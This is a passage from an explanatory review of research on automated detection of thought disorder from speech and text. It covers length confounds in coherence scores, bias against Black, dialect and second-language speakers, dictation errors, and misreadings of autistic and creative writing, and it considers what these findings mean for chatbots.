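The German speakers answered questions about times they had felt sad, afraid, angry or happy. The Russian speakers described two comic strips, explained how to assemble a chair and told a story about a present they remembered. People who were ill said much less.

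| Group | People | Average words per task |
|---|---:|---:|
| German speakers with psychosis | 59 | 145 |
| Healthy German speakers | 20 | 232 |
| Russian speakers with psychosis | 31 | 93 |
| Russian speakers with mainly depressive symptoms | 18 | 96 |
| Healthy Russian speakers | 30 | 184 |

Among the German patients, average sentence length was the simple measure that correlated best with the severity of symptoms, at −0.28. A few complicated measures did slightly better, including some based on word networks, which reached −0.31, and some based on sentence similarity. Among the Russian patients, no measure did better than the number of words, at −0.35. No complicated measure had a higher AUC than the best simple one for separating patients from healthy people in either language.

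Many of the complicated measures may also work partly because they reflect length. Stein and colleagues found that measures did better the more closely they correlated with the simple counts. Adding any one of these measures to the best count, together with facts such as age and education, explained at most another 10% of the variation in severity.

This is a serious problem for software that claims to detect disorganised thinking, since it may mostly be detecting people who say less. But the study's sample favoured word counts, because most of the patients had mainly negative symptoms, which include saying little. For positive symptoms in the Russian group, several network measures beat word count. In the phone diaries that Chen and colleagues studied, the more disorganised speakers talked for longer, so a rule that treated short answers as a warning sign would have tended to flag the less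 disorganised speakers.

The samples were also small, and the researchers call their results exploratory. They still think complicated measures could help with particular signs such as derailment, the sign that matters most for chatbots. But any developer who says a coherence score detects illness should first show that it does better than counting words.

### Telling one illness from another

The table of word counts also shows that the measure that best identified psychosis could hardly tell it from depression, since Russian speakers with psychosis averaged 93 words and those with mainly depressive symptoms averaged 96. The other measures overlapped too, and how well a measure identified one illness had a correlation of 0.85 with how well it identified the other. One exception was particles, small words such as "not", which people with psychosis used more than normal and people with depression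 used slightly less.

Rocca and colleagues' report that models performed worse when they had to distinguish several diagnoses comes from Hansen and colleagues (2023). Confusing psychosis with depression might matter little if a chatbot only suggested seeing a doctor, but it would matter a great deal if the chatbot named a condition or told someone else that the user was psychotic.

Van der Zande, van Cranenburgh and Tsiwah (2026), in *From thought to language*, compared schizophrenia with Wernicke's aphasia, in which brain damage, often from a stroke, leaves people speaking fluently but without much meaning. Doctors sometimes mistake the aphasia for psychosis, which delays stroke treatment. The researchers trained classifiers on grammar and word similarity, and separately asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to sort the transcripts without training it for the task. Guessing would be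 right about half the time.

| Comparison | Best trained classifier | Mistral with a simple prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aphasia and healthy speakers | 97% | 79% |
| Aphasia and schizophrenia | 93% | 79% |
| Schizophrenia and healthy speakers | 65% | 64% |
| The two groups of healthy speakers | 97% | Not tested |

The last row is a reason to be cautious about the others, because it shows that even the healthy speakers in the aphasia data could be told apart from those in the schizophrenia data. One group had an average age of 76 and the other of 30, and different teams had recorded and transcribed them. A classifier that learned these differences could also separate aphasia from schizophrenia without learning anything about either illness. Mistral could not have learned them from the data, so its 79% is better evidence that the two kinds of speech differ.

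The 65% for schizophrenia is low compared with earlier work. Van der Zande and colleagues cite a 2021 study that reached 87% using an earlier version of the same data, in which the patients and the healthy speakers had not all done the same tasks. The later version was better balanced, and some of the differences disappeared. The patients' speech was also only mildly disordered and the transcripts were short, which may account for part of the fall. But a chatbot would usually have to deal with mild disorder and short texts too.

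Both patients and healthy people also used words that were less closely related when asked to talk about themselves than when asked how things had been going. If researchers ask patients one question and healthy people another, their software can detect the difference between the questions rather than between the groups.

### From recorded speech to typed chat

None of these studies tested software on messages typed to a chatbot. Volunteers spoke, usually for a minute or more, about something the researchers had chosen. The phone diaries are the closest to everyday chat, because people recorded them on their own and could add whatever they liked. But the diaries were spoken, and everyone who recorded them heard voices.

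The most obvious obstacle is the train message's length. It has 24 words, and software would treat it as one sentence because its writer uses only commas. A sentence-similarity score needs at least two sentences, and Premananth and Espy-Wilson left out any answer with fewer than three. The message would fill less than a quarter of the window that Stein and colleagues used for word networks, and less than half of the 64-token window that worked best on the diaries. It would fill windows of 8 or 16 tokens, and scores from these still correlated with the diary ratings at 0.31 to 0.38. But with the diaries, the software could search a whole recording for its strangest passage, and the train message is only one passage.

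A developer could join a user's messages into a longer text, but people change the subject in chat for good reasons. If someone asked about trains, then a recipe, then a rash, the combined text would get a low coherence score. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each picture description separately, since nobody expects a description of one picture to follow from another. They knew where each description began and ended. Chat software would have to decide whether the user had started a new subject or lost track of the old one, which is what the score is meant to determine.

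Word count worked well in the laboratory, where a ten-word answer to a request for a story may be a sign that the speaker is unwell. It is almost useless in chat, because people type short messages like "trains thursday before lunch" to save time. Text also lacks pauses and tone of voice. Voice products would capture both, but they would also introduce transcription errors. In the diaries, automatic transcription got about 15% of words wrong and made more mistakes with disorganised speakers, so some of the incoherence in a transcript may come from the software.

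Perplexity can be calculated for any text, but typing errors, pasted spreadsheet cells and private abbreviations all raise it. Researchers usually remove this kind of noise by transcribing speech carefully and deleting stray sounds. A chatbot receives messages unedited, and its users' dialects and first languages can also affect perplexity.

Having the model apply a rating scale is the easiest method to transfer, because the model can rate a message of any length and allow for an obvious typo or a pasted table. It might therefore avoid some of the mistakes a coherence score would make. But o3-mini's agreement with clinicians fell sharply when it had to rate open interviews, and a chat about trains contains even less of what a clinician would ask about. Newer models may do better than those in these studies, most of which are one or two years old, but they still cannot recover information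 that the user never typed.

Comparing people with their own earlier speech avoids some of these problems, since someone who always writes in fragments would not stand out. Morrin and Matthew Nour, commenting on the Dutch study, suggest giving patients a short weekly speech task to make this comparison. A chatbot with lasting memory could try something similar with ordinary messages. But the weekly task keeps the question the same, so a change in speech is more likely to come from the person than from the question.

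Old messages may also be less useful than they seem. When Chen, Horga and Escola gave o3-mini transcripts of patients' earlier interviews, its ratings improved only when it also got the scores that clinicians had given at the time. A chatbot that remembers a user's old messages doesn't have such scores.

Software told aphasia from healthy speech far more accurately than it told schizophrenia from healthy speech, probably because aphasia damages the words and grammar themselves. This gives some support to treating a sudden breakdown of language as a possible emergency while ignoring digressions. But the people with aphasia were speaking rather than typing, and most had substantial difficulties that doctors had already diagnosed. A developer would still need to test whether a model can distinguish the first garbled message of a stroke from ordinary typing errors.

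## Dialect and second-language use

Software that scores incoherence compares a speaker's words with the text it learned from. If that text contains little of the speaker's dialect, ordinary speech in that dialect can score as incoherent.

Suppose a user in Glasgow writes, "away for the messages, whats open till 8". In Scots, "the messages" means the shopping. Software that learned the word mostly from text about phones and email would give it a vector far from those of words about shopping. Or suppose a speaker of African American English says "she be working Sundays", which means she usually works on Sundays. The grammar follows a regular rule, but a model trained on few examples of this use of "be" will give the word a low probability, and perplexity will rise.

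Sentence length can also change a score, even if the software covers every word and rule of grammar. This turned out to matter most in the study that first raised concerns about race.

### Lower coherence scores for Black speakers

In *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk* (2021), Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues tested sentence similarity on 77 people aged 16 to 30 from the Chicago area. Interviews had identified 36 as at high risk of psychosis, and the other 41 were healthy. Each person described a challenge they had overcome, a memory that defined them, a turning point and an unusual memory. Professionals transcribed the answers, and the researchers removed fillers such as "um" and "you know".

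The researchers then calculated 13 coherence scores for each person, which measured how similar each sentence was to the next. The scores used different ways of turning words and sentences into vectors. The healthy group scored higher on three of them, but none of these differences were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running so many tests. The groups also didn't differ in how quickly people drifted from their first sentence, which was assessed with a separate set of measures.

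The researchers then examined what the scores that had separated the groups were measuring. The table gives the results for one of these scores. If that score measured thought disorder, it should have fallen as symptoms rose, giving strongly negative correlations in the last two rows.

| Compared with the coherence score | People | Correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average sentence length | 77 | 0.66 |
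| Score on a word-reading test | 77 | 0.36 |
| Clinicians' rating of disorganised communication | 36 | −0.08 |
| Clinicians' total for disorganised symptoms | 36 | −0.26 |

Neither correlation with symptoms was statistically reliable, although 36 people are too few to rule out a modest link. Black participants also scored lower than White participants in both the healthy and high-risk groups. The same team's editorial, *Racial and Ethnic Biases in Computational Approaches to Psychopathology* (2021), says that the software tended to rate Black participants with no symptoms as if their speech showed thought disorder.

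The healthy group included only seven Black people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, and Hitczenko and colleagues ask for a larger study. Black participants also made up 37% of the high-risk group but 17% of the healthy group, so any score that runs lower for Black speakers would seem to detect some risk of psychosis in this sample, even if it were unrelated to that risk.

### Why short sentences score as incoherent

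When the researchers considered sentence length, reading score and race together, only sentence length still predicted coherence. White participants averaged 32 words per sentence and Black participants 26. The racial gap in coherence scores therefore seems to come largely from the difference in sentence length.

Length matters because the software usually builds a sentence's vector by averaging the vectors of its words. The average of 30 dice rolls is usually much closer to 3.5 than the average of three rolls. In the same way, the vectors of long sentences end up near the average for the language, so they look alike whatever the sentences are about.

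A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each word's vector consists of a part that all words share and a part that varies at random. Two sentences of n randomly chosen words will then have a similarity of roughly

n / (n + k)

where k measures how large the random part is compared with the shared part. If k is 4, sentences of 32 words have a similarity of 0.89, sentences of 26 words 0.87 and sentences of four words 0.50. None of these sentences means anything, yet the longer ones score as more coherent.

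Hitczenko and colleagues showed with their own data that sentence length alone can affect coherence scores. They replaced every word in the transcripts with a random one, kept the sentence lengths, and recalculated the scores 1,000 times. The healthy group, whose sentences were about two words longer on average, scored as more coherent every time. The real difference between the groups was larger than in 96.1% of these runs, so what people said probably contributed as well.

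The formula's sensitivity to sentence length would be a bigger problem in chat. The gap between Black and White participants was six words in sentences of about 30, but chat messages often have fewer than ten words, and at that length a difference of a few words changes the score much more. Someone who types "trains thursday" and then "before lunch" would score lower than someone who puts the same request into one polite sentence. In the study, transcribers decided where sentences ended, but in chat that depends on whether the user types full stops or presses Enter after every thought. All kinds of people write brief messages, so this error would affect far more users than just those who speak a particular dialect.

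### Racial gaps in human diagnosis

Software would be easier to defend if clinicians did much worse. Clinicians in the United States do diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black people. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, pooled 55 studies and found that the odds of the diagnosis were 2.42 times as high for Black people as for White people.

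An odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when a diagnosis is rare. If 20% of a clinic's White patients have the diagnosis, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 2.42, the odds for Black patients are about 0.6, which means 38% of them have the diagnosis. That is 1.9 times the White rate, still a very large gap.

Structured interviews, which give everyone the same questions and scoring rules, should shrink the gap if clinicians' free judgement caused it. The odds ratio was 1.77 in the 14 studies that used them and 2.43 in the 41 that did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Structured interviews may help a little, but they do not remove the gap.

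There are two main explanations, and both are probably partly right. One is that clinicians misread Black patients. *The weaponization of medicine* (Faber, Khanna Roy and colleagues, 2023) argues that White clinicians often feel less empathy for Black patients and so mistake sadness for anger and fear for paranoia. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* (Bazargan-Hejazi, Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) found a pattern that fits this account in 1,155 American office visits by people with schizophrenia or a related diagnosis. Black patients had 1.94 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis but only 0.42 times the odds of a diagnosis of schizoaffective disorder, which clinicians will miss if they overlook mood symptoms. However, the survey recorded only the doctors' diagnoses, so it cannot show which were wrong.

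The other explanation is that psychosis is more common among Black Americans because of the conditions many of them live in. In *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US*, van der Ven, Olino and colleagues (2024) found an odds ratio of 2.07 for schizophrenia among Black people. They also found that Black people reported slightly more psychotic symptoms and experiences, which biased diagnosis cannot easily explain. Psychiatric Times' *Examining Ethnoracial Disparities in the Prevalence of Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* (2026) is an interview with Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist who worked on a national household survey that used structured clinical interviews. The survey found more schizophrenia-spectrum disorders among Black adults than White adults, but the gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant once researchers accounted for neighbourhood disadvantage.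 Olfson still warns that clinicians too readily diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients whose symptoms come from trauma or a mood disorder.

If psychosis really is more common in a group, software could reasonably flag more of that group's members, provided the extra flags fell on people who were ill. But the coherence scores ran lower for healthy Black participants too, and a user's dialect or sentence length doesn't show whether that user is ill.

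It is harder to say how much of the gap in diagnosis comes from the way patients speak. In *Dem sey mi mad*, Knight, Yang and Jarvis (2024) describe a case adapted from a Montreal clinic, in which a 21-year-old Afro-Caribbean man was referred with a diagnosis of psychosis. His first language was a creolised form of English. He mumbled, and the consultants sometimes found him hard to understand, but they found no thought disorder or delusions and thought he was more likely depressed and overwhelmed by his circumstances. He did hear voices under stress, and an untreated neurological condition gave him an odd manner, so the original diagnosis may have had nothing to do with Creole. The case shows that a careful listener can tell unfamiliar speech from disordered speech, but not how often other clinicians fail to.

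Knight and colleagues also quote the psychologist Arthur Whaley, who argued that Black patients may say little about themselves to White clinicians because they have learned from experience to be wary, and that clinicians may interpret this reserve as a symptom. Brief, guarded answers could look like poverty of speech. They would also tend to have short sentences, which lower coherence scores. Users who distrust a company's chatbot might write the same way.

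### Signs of depression that do not carry over

Bias can make software miss people's conditions as well as flag them wrongly. Rai and colleagues (2024) reported in *PNAS* that software could predict depression from the Facebook posts of White people but not from those of Black people. They suggested that depression may not show in Black people's language, according to a reply by De Freitas (2024), *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* The word "I" seems to have been one sign that did not apply to both groups. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* cites evidence that using it often on social media was associated with depression in White people but not in Black people.

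De Freitas thinks the signs may have been absent because the posts were on Facebook. Posts there are public, and many people hide mental illness for fear of being judged. Racism may give Black people additional reasons to hide it. Private conversations, including those with chatbots, are longer and may be franker. The objection is plausible, but De Freitas did not test it, so we can't assume that the signs would reappear in chat.

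Under either explanation, a marker that works for one group of people in one setting may be worthless for another. Software that detected depression by counting the word "I" might look accurate in a mostly White test group and then miss depressed Black users. This evidence concerns depression, and word counts are only one part of form, so it does not show that signs of psychosis fail in the same way.

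### Writing in a second language

More than half of the world's population speaks more than one language, and many people write to chatbots in a language that is not their first. *Rethinking language, cognition and assessment in psychosis* (Just, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) explains how bilingualism can mislead a clinician. Bilingual people may know as many words in total as anyone else, but they tend to know fewer in each language. They also understand many more words than they use. Someone who learned English at work may discuss invoices fluently but struggle to describe a bad night, and a listener could mistake the hesitant, sparse answers for poverty of speech.

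Habits from a first language can cause subtler errors. Palaniyappan notes that English speakers with thought disorder use fewer articles and prepositions, relative to other small grammatical words. Tamil has no articles and puts its equivalents of "in" and "from" after the noun. A healthy Tamil speaker who writes "need train Leeds Thursday, return ticket also" could therefore resemble an English-speaking patient on this measure. Bilingual speakers also differ in how closely the meanings of their words are related, which could affect their coherence scores.

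Many bilingual people switch languages within a message. A user might write, "can you move my cita to Thursday, porque my mum is in hospital". Another bilingual person would read this easily, but a model trained only on English would assign "cita" and "porque" a very low probability. Models trained on many languages should do better, though the point of the switch may still be harder to predict.

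Machine translation can make a healthy writer look disordered. A German speaker who doesn't understand something may say "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof". Translated word for word, this becomes "I understand only train station", which looks like a loose association. Translation may also hide real disorder, because a system that produces fluent English could tidy up a message that was hard to follow in the original.

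Research on bilingual patients has not established how large these effects are. In *Assessment of Psychiatric Symptomatology in Bilingual Psychotic Patients*, Erkoreka, Ozamiz-Etxebarria and colleagues (2020) found only four studies that had rated symptoms in patients' first and second languages. The studies included 283 patients, who spoke Spanish and English or Afrikaans and English. One study used a test of thought disorder, and the others mainly used a general scale of psychiatric symptoms.

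Three studies found more severe symptoms when patients spoke their first language. The fourth found a very large difference in the opposite direction, and nobody has explained why. The average therefore depends heavily on how the four results are combined. The figures below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean raters found more symptoms in the first language.

| Studies included | Assuming one true effect | Allowing the true effect to vary |
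|---|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.44 | 0.12 (not reliable) |
| Without the outlier | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The four studies disagree sharply, so the combined result that allows for variation between them is more believable. Its range of uncertainty runs from −0.80 to 1.03, which means the true effect could be large in either direction. Removing the outlying study gives a clearer answer, but its surprising result is not a good enough reason to exclude it.

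Because all of these people were already ill, the studies can suggest whether a second language hides or exaggerates a patient's symptoms, but not how often a healthy person writing in a second language would seem disordered. That rate matters more for a chatbot with millions of such users. If the three studies are right, a chatbot could both flag healthy people for their grammar and miss ill people whose symptoms show less in English.

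Relying on content instead of form does not remove the problem. Just and colleagues report that people tend to express less emotion in a language they are less comfortable with, so a frightened user may sound calm in English if it is their second language. A chatbot could tell the user that they can write in whichever language they prefer.

### Dictation errors

As with the phone diaries, transcription software may cause some of the incoherence in a dictated message. It might transcribe "I need the fare to Leeds" as "I need the fair two leads".

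Hitczenko and colleagues cite research by Koenecke and colleagues in which speech recognition made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. If a system gets one word in ten wrong for one user and one in five for another, a 20-word dictated message will contain, on average, two wrong words for the first user and four for the second, even if both speak equally clearly.

Hitczenko and colleagues think such errors have very likely already affected research that looks for schizophrenia in recorded voices. The figures come from 2020, and speech recognition has become more accurate on average since then, but the gap may not have closed. Developers can check by comparing error rates between groups of speakers. A chatbot can also show users the transcript before replying. If it receives only the finished text, it can ask whether a strange phrase is a dictation mistake, which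 is more useful than asking how the user is feeling.

### Separate norms for different groups

One proposed remedy is to compare people with others like them. If healthy Black speakers score lower on average, software could use a lower cut-off for them, and it could do the same for people writing in a second language.

A lower cut-off for coherence would cause fewer false alarms among healthy Black users, but Black users who were ill would have to become more disorganised before the software flagged them. A settlement for former American football players with brain injuries had a similar problem. Players could claim money if tests showed that their thinking had declined enough. Faber and colleagues describe how the scoring assumed that Black players had started from a lower level, so they had to show a greater decline than other players to qualify. The practice ended only in 2021, after a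 public outcry.

A single adjustment for a speaker's background may not even correct the average score. Palaniyappan cites research by Haimo and Holzman in which healthy people from lower social classes had higher thought disorder scores than other healthy people, while patients with schizophrenia from lower social classes had lower scores than other patients. Lowering the scores of everyone from lower social classes by the same amount would reduce false alarms among healthy people but make it even harder to recognise illness in the patients.

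A chatbot would also need to know which group a user belonged to. Guessing someone's race from their writing in order to judge their sanity more fairly would add one intrusive inference to another. The groups are also too broad, since many Black Americans do not speak African American English and its speakers do not all use it the same way.

Just and colleagues recommend asking second-language speakers directly about their language background. Full questionnaires take 30 minutes to an hour or more, but a clinician can instead ask which languages someone knows, how well they know them, how much they use them and when they learned them. These questions are sensible in a clinic but would be out of place in a chat about train times, unless the user had asked the chatbot to monitor their health.

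It would be better to correct for whatever distorts the score than for race. In the Chicago study, that would mean adjusting for sentence length, which can be done for everyone without guessing their race. But some people speak in short sentences because they are ill, so the adjustment would remove some evidence of illness along with the bias. In the research by Stein and colleagues described earlier, simple counts of length did about as well as more complicated measures, so it is unclear how much useful information would remain after the adjustment.

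### Comparing users with their own past

Comparing a user's messages with their own earlier ones is fairer than comparing them with a group norm, and it requires no data on the user's race or first language.

Comparing a user's writing with their own past writing works less well for people who change how they write to suit the occasion. Someone may draft a job application in formal English in the morning and ask about dinner in African American English in the evening. A bilingual user may switch languages when tired, or start dictating after months of typing. Any of these changes could look like a decline. People who speak only the standard form of a language make fewer such changes, so a personal baseline could still produce more false alarms for everyone else.

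A developer could keep separate baselines for each language, for typing and dictation, and for formal and informal writing. Each baseline would then be based on fewer messages, and the software would have to select the right one before checking whether anything had changed.

### More varied training data

Hitczenko and colleagues point out that developers have often trained these systems mainly on samples from White people. Training on more dialects should help a model recognise their words and grammar. It would not remove the effect of sentence length, because random words produced that effect.

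More data can also reproduce human mistakes. If clinicians too often label Black patients' speech as disordered, software trained to match those labels will do the same, and more reliably as the number of biased labels grows. Researchers would need transcripts from people whose diagnoses they had established with particular care, and from many healthy speakers of each dialect.

Palaniyappan gives another example of software learning the wrong thing. If people who left school early are more likely to develop psychosis and also have lower coherence scores, the software might seem to predict psychosis when it is really detecting a lack of schooling. It would then stop working in a place where nearly everyone finishes school. Researchers can catch this only if they record facts such as schooling and report accuracy separately for each group. Hitczenko and colleagues want them to do so before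 anyone uses the software on patients, since faults are much easier to fix early.

### Do newer models make fewer mistakes?

Newer language models were trained on far more dialect, slang and second-language English than older ones. De Freitas makes this argument about the depression study, which used BERT, a 2018 model trained only on books and Wikipedia. A current chatbot would probably interpret "the messages" in the Glasgow example as groceries and answer with supermarket opening times.

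The direct evidence is limited and somewhat discouraging. Hitczenko and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis with BERT and another model, both of which use a word's context, unlike the older methods. BERT is very old by current standards, so this is weak evidence about today's chatbots. But it shows that representing words better doesn't help much if the score still depends on sentence length.

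A model that reads the whole message and judges it against a clinical scale avoids that problem because it doesn't average anything. But it could still be biased against a dialect it interprets accurately. Similarly, an interviewer can understand every word a candidate says and still think less of them for their accent. A model learns from text in which people express such attitudes, so it may associate a dialect with being uneducated, aggressive or unwell. Training on more dialect text could make its interpretations more accurate without removing those associations.

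Developers can test for this by writing the same request in a dialect and in standard English, matching meaning and length as closely as possible, and comparing the replies. Linguists call this a matched-guise test when they use it on human listeners. If "Are you feeling all right?" appears more often in replies to "she be working Sundays" than in replies to "she usually works Sundays", the dialect is affecting the replies. Developers should also include messages from people who actually are disorganised in each dialect, since a model could pass the comparison by never expressing concern about anyone.

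## Neurodivergence and creative writing

Some people connect their ideas in ways that strangers find hard to follow, and have done so all their lives. The best-studied examples are autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who are often called neurodivergent because their minds work differently from most people's. Poets, novelists and comedians can be just as hard to follow, but they do it on purpose. Clinicians have seen thought disorder in all of these groups, including in people who were not psychotic.

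### Thought disorder ratings in autism and ADHD

In *A Controlled Study Of Formal Thought Disorder in Children with Autism*, Van der Gaag, Caplan and colleagues (2005) tested 72 Dutch children with an average age of about ten. Each child retold two recorded stories and made up another. Raters who didn't know the diagnoses watched videos of the children and counted illogical remarks and loose associations, which were moves to an unrelated topic without preparing the listener.

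| Group | Children | At least one loose association | More than two | Total thought disorder score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Autism | 14 | 71% | 36% | 0.55 |
| Multiple complex developmental disorder | 20 | 65% | 35% | 0.46 |
| ADHD | 13 | 42% | 8% | 0.25 |
| Anxiety disorders | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |
| No diagnosis | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0.04 |

Multiple complex developmental disorder is a proposed diagnosis for children with autistic social difficulties, extreme anxieties and disordered thinking, so a high score in that group is unsurprising. The autistic children's scores are more striking, and the researchers concluded that they reflected poor communication skills rather than early psychosis. They point out that thought disorder researchers use "loose association" for what others call trouble staying on topic.

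This is probably right about autism, but the study had no schizophrenia group and did not follow the children up. Earlier work had found that up to 17% of children with the complex disorder met the criteria for schizophrenia as adults, but the ratings did not distinguish children with this disorder from the autistic children. The samples were far too small to show that the two groups were alike, but the result gives no reason to think that loose associations can identify which children will become psychotic.

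The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Formal Thought Disorder and Executive Functioning in Children and Adolescents* used the same scale and found average scores of only 0.13 in autistic participants and 0.09 in controls. A control had the highest score, 0.63. The Dutch team accepted only autistic children who met an old and very strict definition of autism, which may be why those children scored so much higher.

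*Thought Disorder in Attention-Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (Caplan, Guthrie and colleagues, 2001) compared 115 children with ADHD, 88 with schizophrenia and 190 with neither, all aged 8 to 15. Both diagnosed groups showed thought disorder, but it was milder and took fewer forms in the children with ADHD. In those children, but not in the children with schizophrenia, it was associated with IQ, attention and working memory. Someone with ADHD may change the subject because they have lost track of what they were saying, or because they want to mention something before they forget it.

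Autistic adults seem to show a different pattern from autistic children. Rumsey, Andreasen and Rapoport (1986), in *Thought, Language, Communication, and Affective Flattening in Autistic Adults*, rated interviews with 14 autistic adults. The adults often spoke little, said little of substance or repeated themselves, but showed significantly less derailment and illogical speech than patients with schizophrenia or mania. If that holds more widely, autistic adults are least likely to show derailment and illogical speech, the signs that are easiest to recognise in text.

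That study is small and 40 years old, and newer work has not settled the matter. *Study of Formal Thought disorder symptoms in adults* (Ricci, Iannotta and colleagues, 2025) recruited 23 autistic adults and found that thought disorder scores rose with scores on a standard autism assessment (r = 0.61). The reported statistics imply that this correlation came from only about 13 people, and the study had no comparison group.

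### Where the signs overlap

Suppose an autistic user who loves trains writes, "the 158s are back on it so is the 9:14 still a squash". A 158 is a type of British train, often only two carriages long, and the user wants to know if the 9:14 will be crowded. The message starts in the middle of a subject, leaves out what a stranger would need to know and doesn't say what "it" is. A clinician could mistake any of these for a loose connection between ideas. Similarly, someone who privately calls their bad days "static" might ask for a dinner recipe "for static", which would look like an invented use of a word.

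These messages become clear once the reader has the missing fact. An intense interest can also make someone's writing unusually coherent, because it keeps returning to one subject. A score that treats low similarity between sentences as a warning sign would not flag that writing. But some researchers have found unusually high similarity in psychosis, and software that treats this as a warning sign too might flag someone for talking about trains all evening.

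*The association between autism and psychosis* (Miles, Golm and Palmer‐Cooper, 2025) describes other ways that autistic traits can resemble psychosis. A clinician may mistake echolalia (repeating other people's words) for a response to hallucinations, or an intense interest for a bizarre idea. Autistic people may also take an interviewer's vague question literally, so someone who answers yes to "Do you hear things other people can't?" may simply have sensitive hearing.

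Delusions and hallucinations may be a better guide. Trevisan, Foss-Feig and colleagues (2020), in *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Schizophrenia Are Better Differentiated by Positive Symptoms*, gave the same assessments to 53 autistic adults, 39 with schizophrenia and 40 with neither diagnosis. Positive symptoms, which include delusions and hallucinations, separated autism from schizophrenia better than negative symptoms did. Autistic people and people with schizophrenia may both say little, but believing that the neighbours are broadcasting one's thoughts is not a feature of autism.

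### Misunderstanding in both directions

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, objects to the assumption that the autistic person is at fault when a conversation fails. In what he calls the "double empathy problem", two people with very different ways of experiencing the world have trouble understanding each other, and both contribute to the failure. For example, the review *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that eye contact and small signals such as "mm-hm" go with better rapport between non-autistic people, while autistic pairs get on better when they use fewer of them.

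The best-known test resembles the children's game of passing a whispered message down a line. According to *Do you feel me?*, chains of only autistic or only non-autistic people passed information on more accurately than mixed chains, whose members also reported less rapport. *The social self* (2026) describes this as support for Milton's theory, because it suggests that autistic people can communicate well with one another. However, a larger replication in 2025 did not find the difference in accuracy. *Do you feel me?* also cites a study in which autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's emotions from photographs, so being autistic does not guarantee that someone will understand another autistic person.

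None of this research tested chatbots. But most of the text that models are trained on was presumably written by people who aren't autistic, so a model may handle non-autistic ways of introducing a subject better. A developer who accepts the double empathy argument should not let a model treat its failure to understand a user as evidence that the user is ill.

### Why autism is not a reason to rule out psychosis

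Autistic people develop psychosis too, and probably more often than others, so a chatbot can't simply ignore disorganised writing from anyone who says they are autistic. *Adverse outcomes for autistic people* (2026), which summarises earlier reviews, reports a pooled estimate that 9.4% of autistic adults have psychosis. Taken at face value, that is more than ten times the lifetime figure of about 0.75% that Miles and colleagues cite for the general population.

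The true difference may be smaller. Miles and colleagues found that people with one diagnosis had seven times the usual odds of having the other, but results varied widely across the studies they pooled, and clinicians sometimes misdiagnose autistic people as psychotic. But misdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A meta-analysis that Miles and colleagues cite found that, among people already at high risk of psychosis, autistic and non-autistic people develop it at similar rates.

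So an exemption would take attention away from a group at higher risk. That would do no harm if the chatbot never drew conclusions from form, but a chatbot that does needs a better rule. Clinicians ask how long someone has spoken this way, because an autistic way of speaking usually goes back to childhood, while psychosis changes how a person speaks. If a user mentions being autistic, that is a good explanation for a lifelong habit of leaving out context, but not for being unable to finish a sentence today after writing clearly last month.

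### Writing that is incoherent on purpose

A poem often compares things that have little in common, so its words have dissimilar vectors and its sentences score low for coherence. Surreal jokes put an unlikely word where the reader expects a likely one, as in "the clock struck butter", which raises perplexity.

Stream-of-consciousness writing deliberately imitates the way a character's thoughts might drift from one association to the next. Someone brainstorming names for a café might also drift on purpose, typing "tidal, second sock, brown study, the wet dog, gran's radio", and the list is useful because its items are unrelated.

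Repetition can also mislead software. In *The ontogeny of discourse structure mimics the development of literature*, Mota, Pinheiro and colleagues (2016) drew word networks for 676 literary texts spanning about 5,000 years, and for the speech of 135 healthy people and 65 people with psychosis. They measured the networks in 30-word windows. Bronze Age texts scored like the speech of children under 12 or people with psychosis, while literature written after about 800 BC scored more like the speech of healthy adults.

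One of the oldest texts, a Sumerian father's advice to his son, opens by repeating "in those days" and "in those nights" with small changes. Mota and colleagues suggest that this repetition helped people memorise stories before they could write them down. They also consider whether psychosis might be a trace of an earlier stage of human language, but the need to memorise is a much simpler explanation of the repetition. Most of the texts were translations, and one of the four measures gave unrelated results for translations and originals. The study is still a useful warning, because a modern song with a chorus could produce the same kind of network.

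### Andreasen on writers and Joyce

Andreasen, who defined the standard signs of thought disorder, had taught literature before training as a psychiatrist. *James Joyce* (Andreasen, 1973) discusses the writer whose novel *Finnegans Wake* depends much more on sound and layered wordplay than on plot. Joyce's daughter Lucia by then lived permanently in a psychiatric hospital. Andreasen thought that Joyce was eccentric and withdrawn but never became psychotic, although his art did. Since a book can't have an illness, it would be clearer to say that Joyce was not psychotic but wrote prose with many of the features that clinicians look for in psychosis.

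The following year, in *The significance of thought disorder in diagnostic evaluations*, Andreasen and two colleagues reported the experiment described earlier, in which clinicians saw more thought disorder in creative writers than in patients with schizophrenia. In *What is Linguistic Creativity in Schizophrenia?*, Delgaram-Nejad, Archer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies to find out why. They suggest that the clinicians mistook signs of verbal creativity for signs of thought disorder, even though thought disorder tends to impair that creativity. This is plausible, but they did not re-examine the original writing samples. The studies also had conflicting findings on whether people with schizophrenia use more or less figurative language than others, so a chatbot could learn little from counting metaphors.

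In *Creativity and Psychosis*, Andreasen and Powers (1975) studied how writers think when they aren't writing. They handed everyday objects, one at a time, to 15 writers from the Iowa Writers' Workshop, 16 patients with mania and 15 with schizophrenia. For each object, participants picked others that belonged with it and explained why. Raters who didn't know the diagnoses scored the responses from 1 to 5.

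| Score | Writers | Mania | Schizophrenia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overinclusion (vague or shifting categories) | 2.26 | 3.31 | 1.46 |
| Idiosyncratic thinking (private or bizarre reasons) | 1.80 | 3.43 | 2.26 |
| Richness (fresh but fitting connections) | 2.86 | 1.50 | 1.26 |

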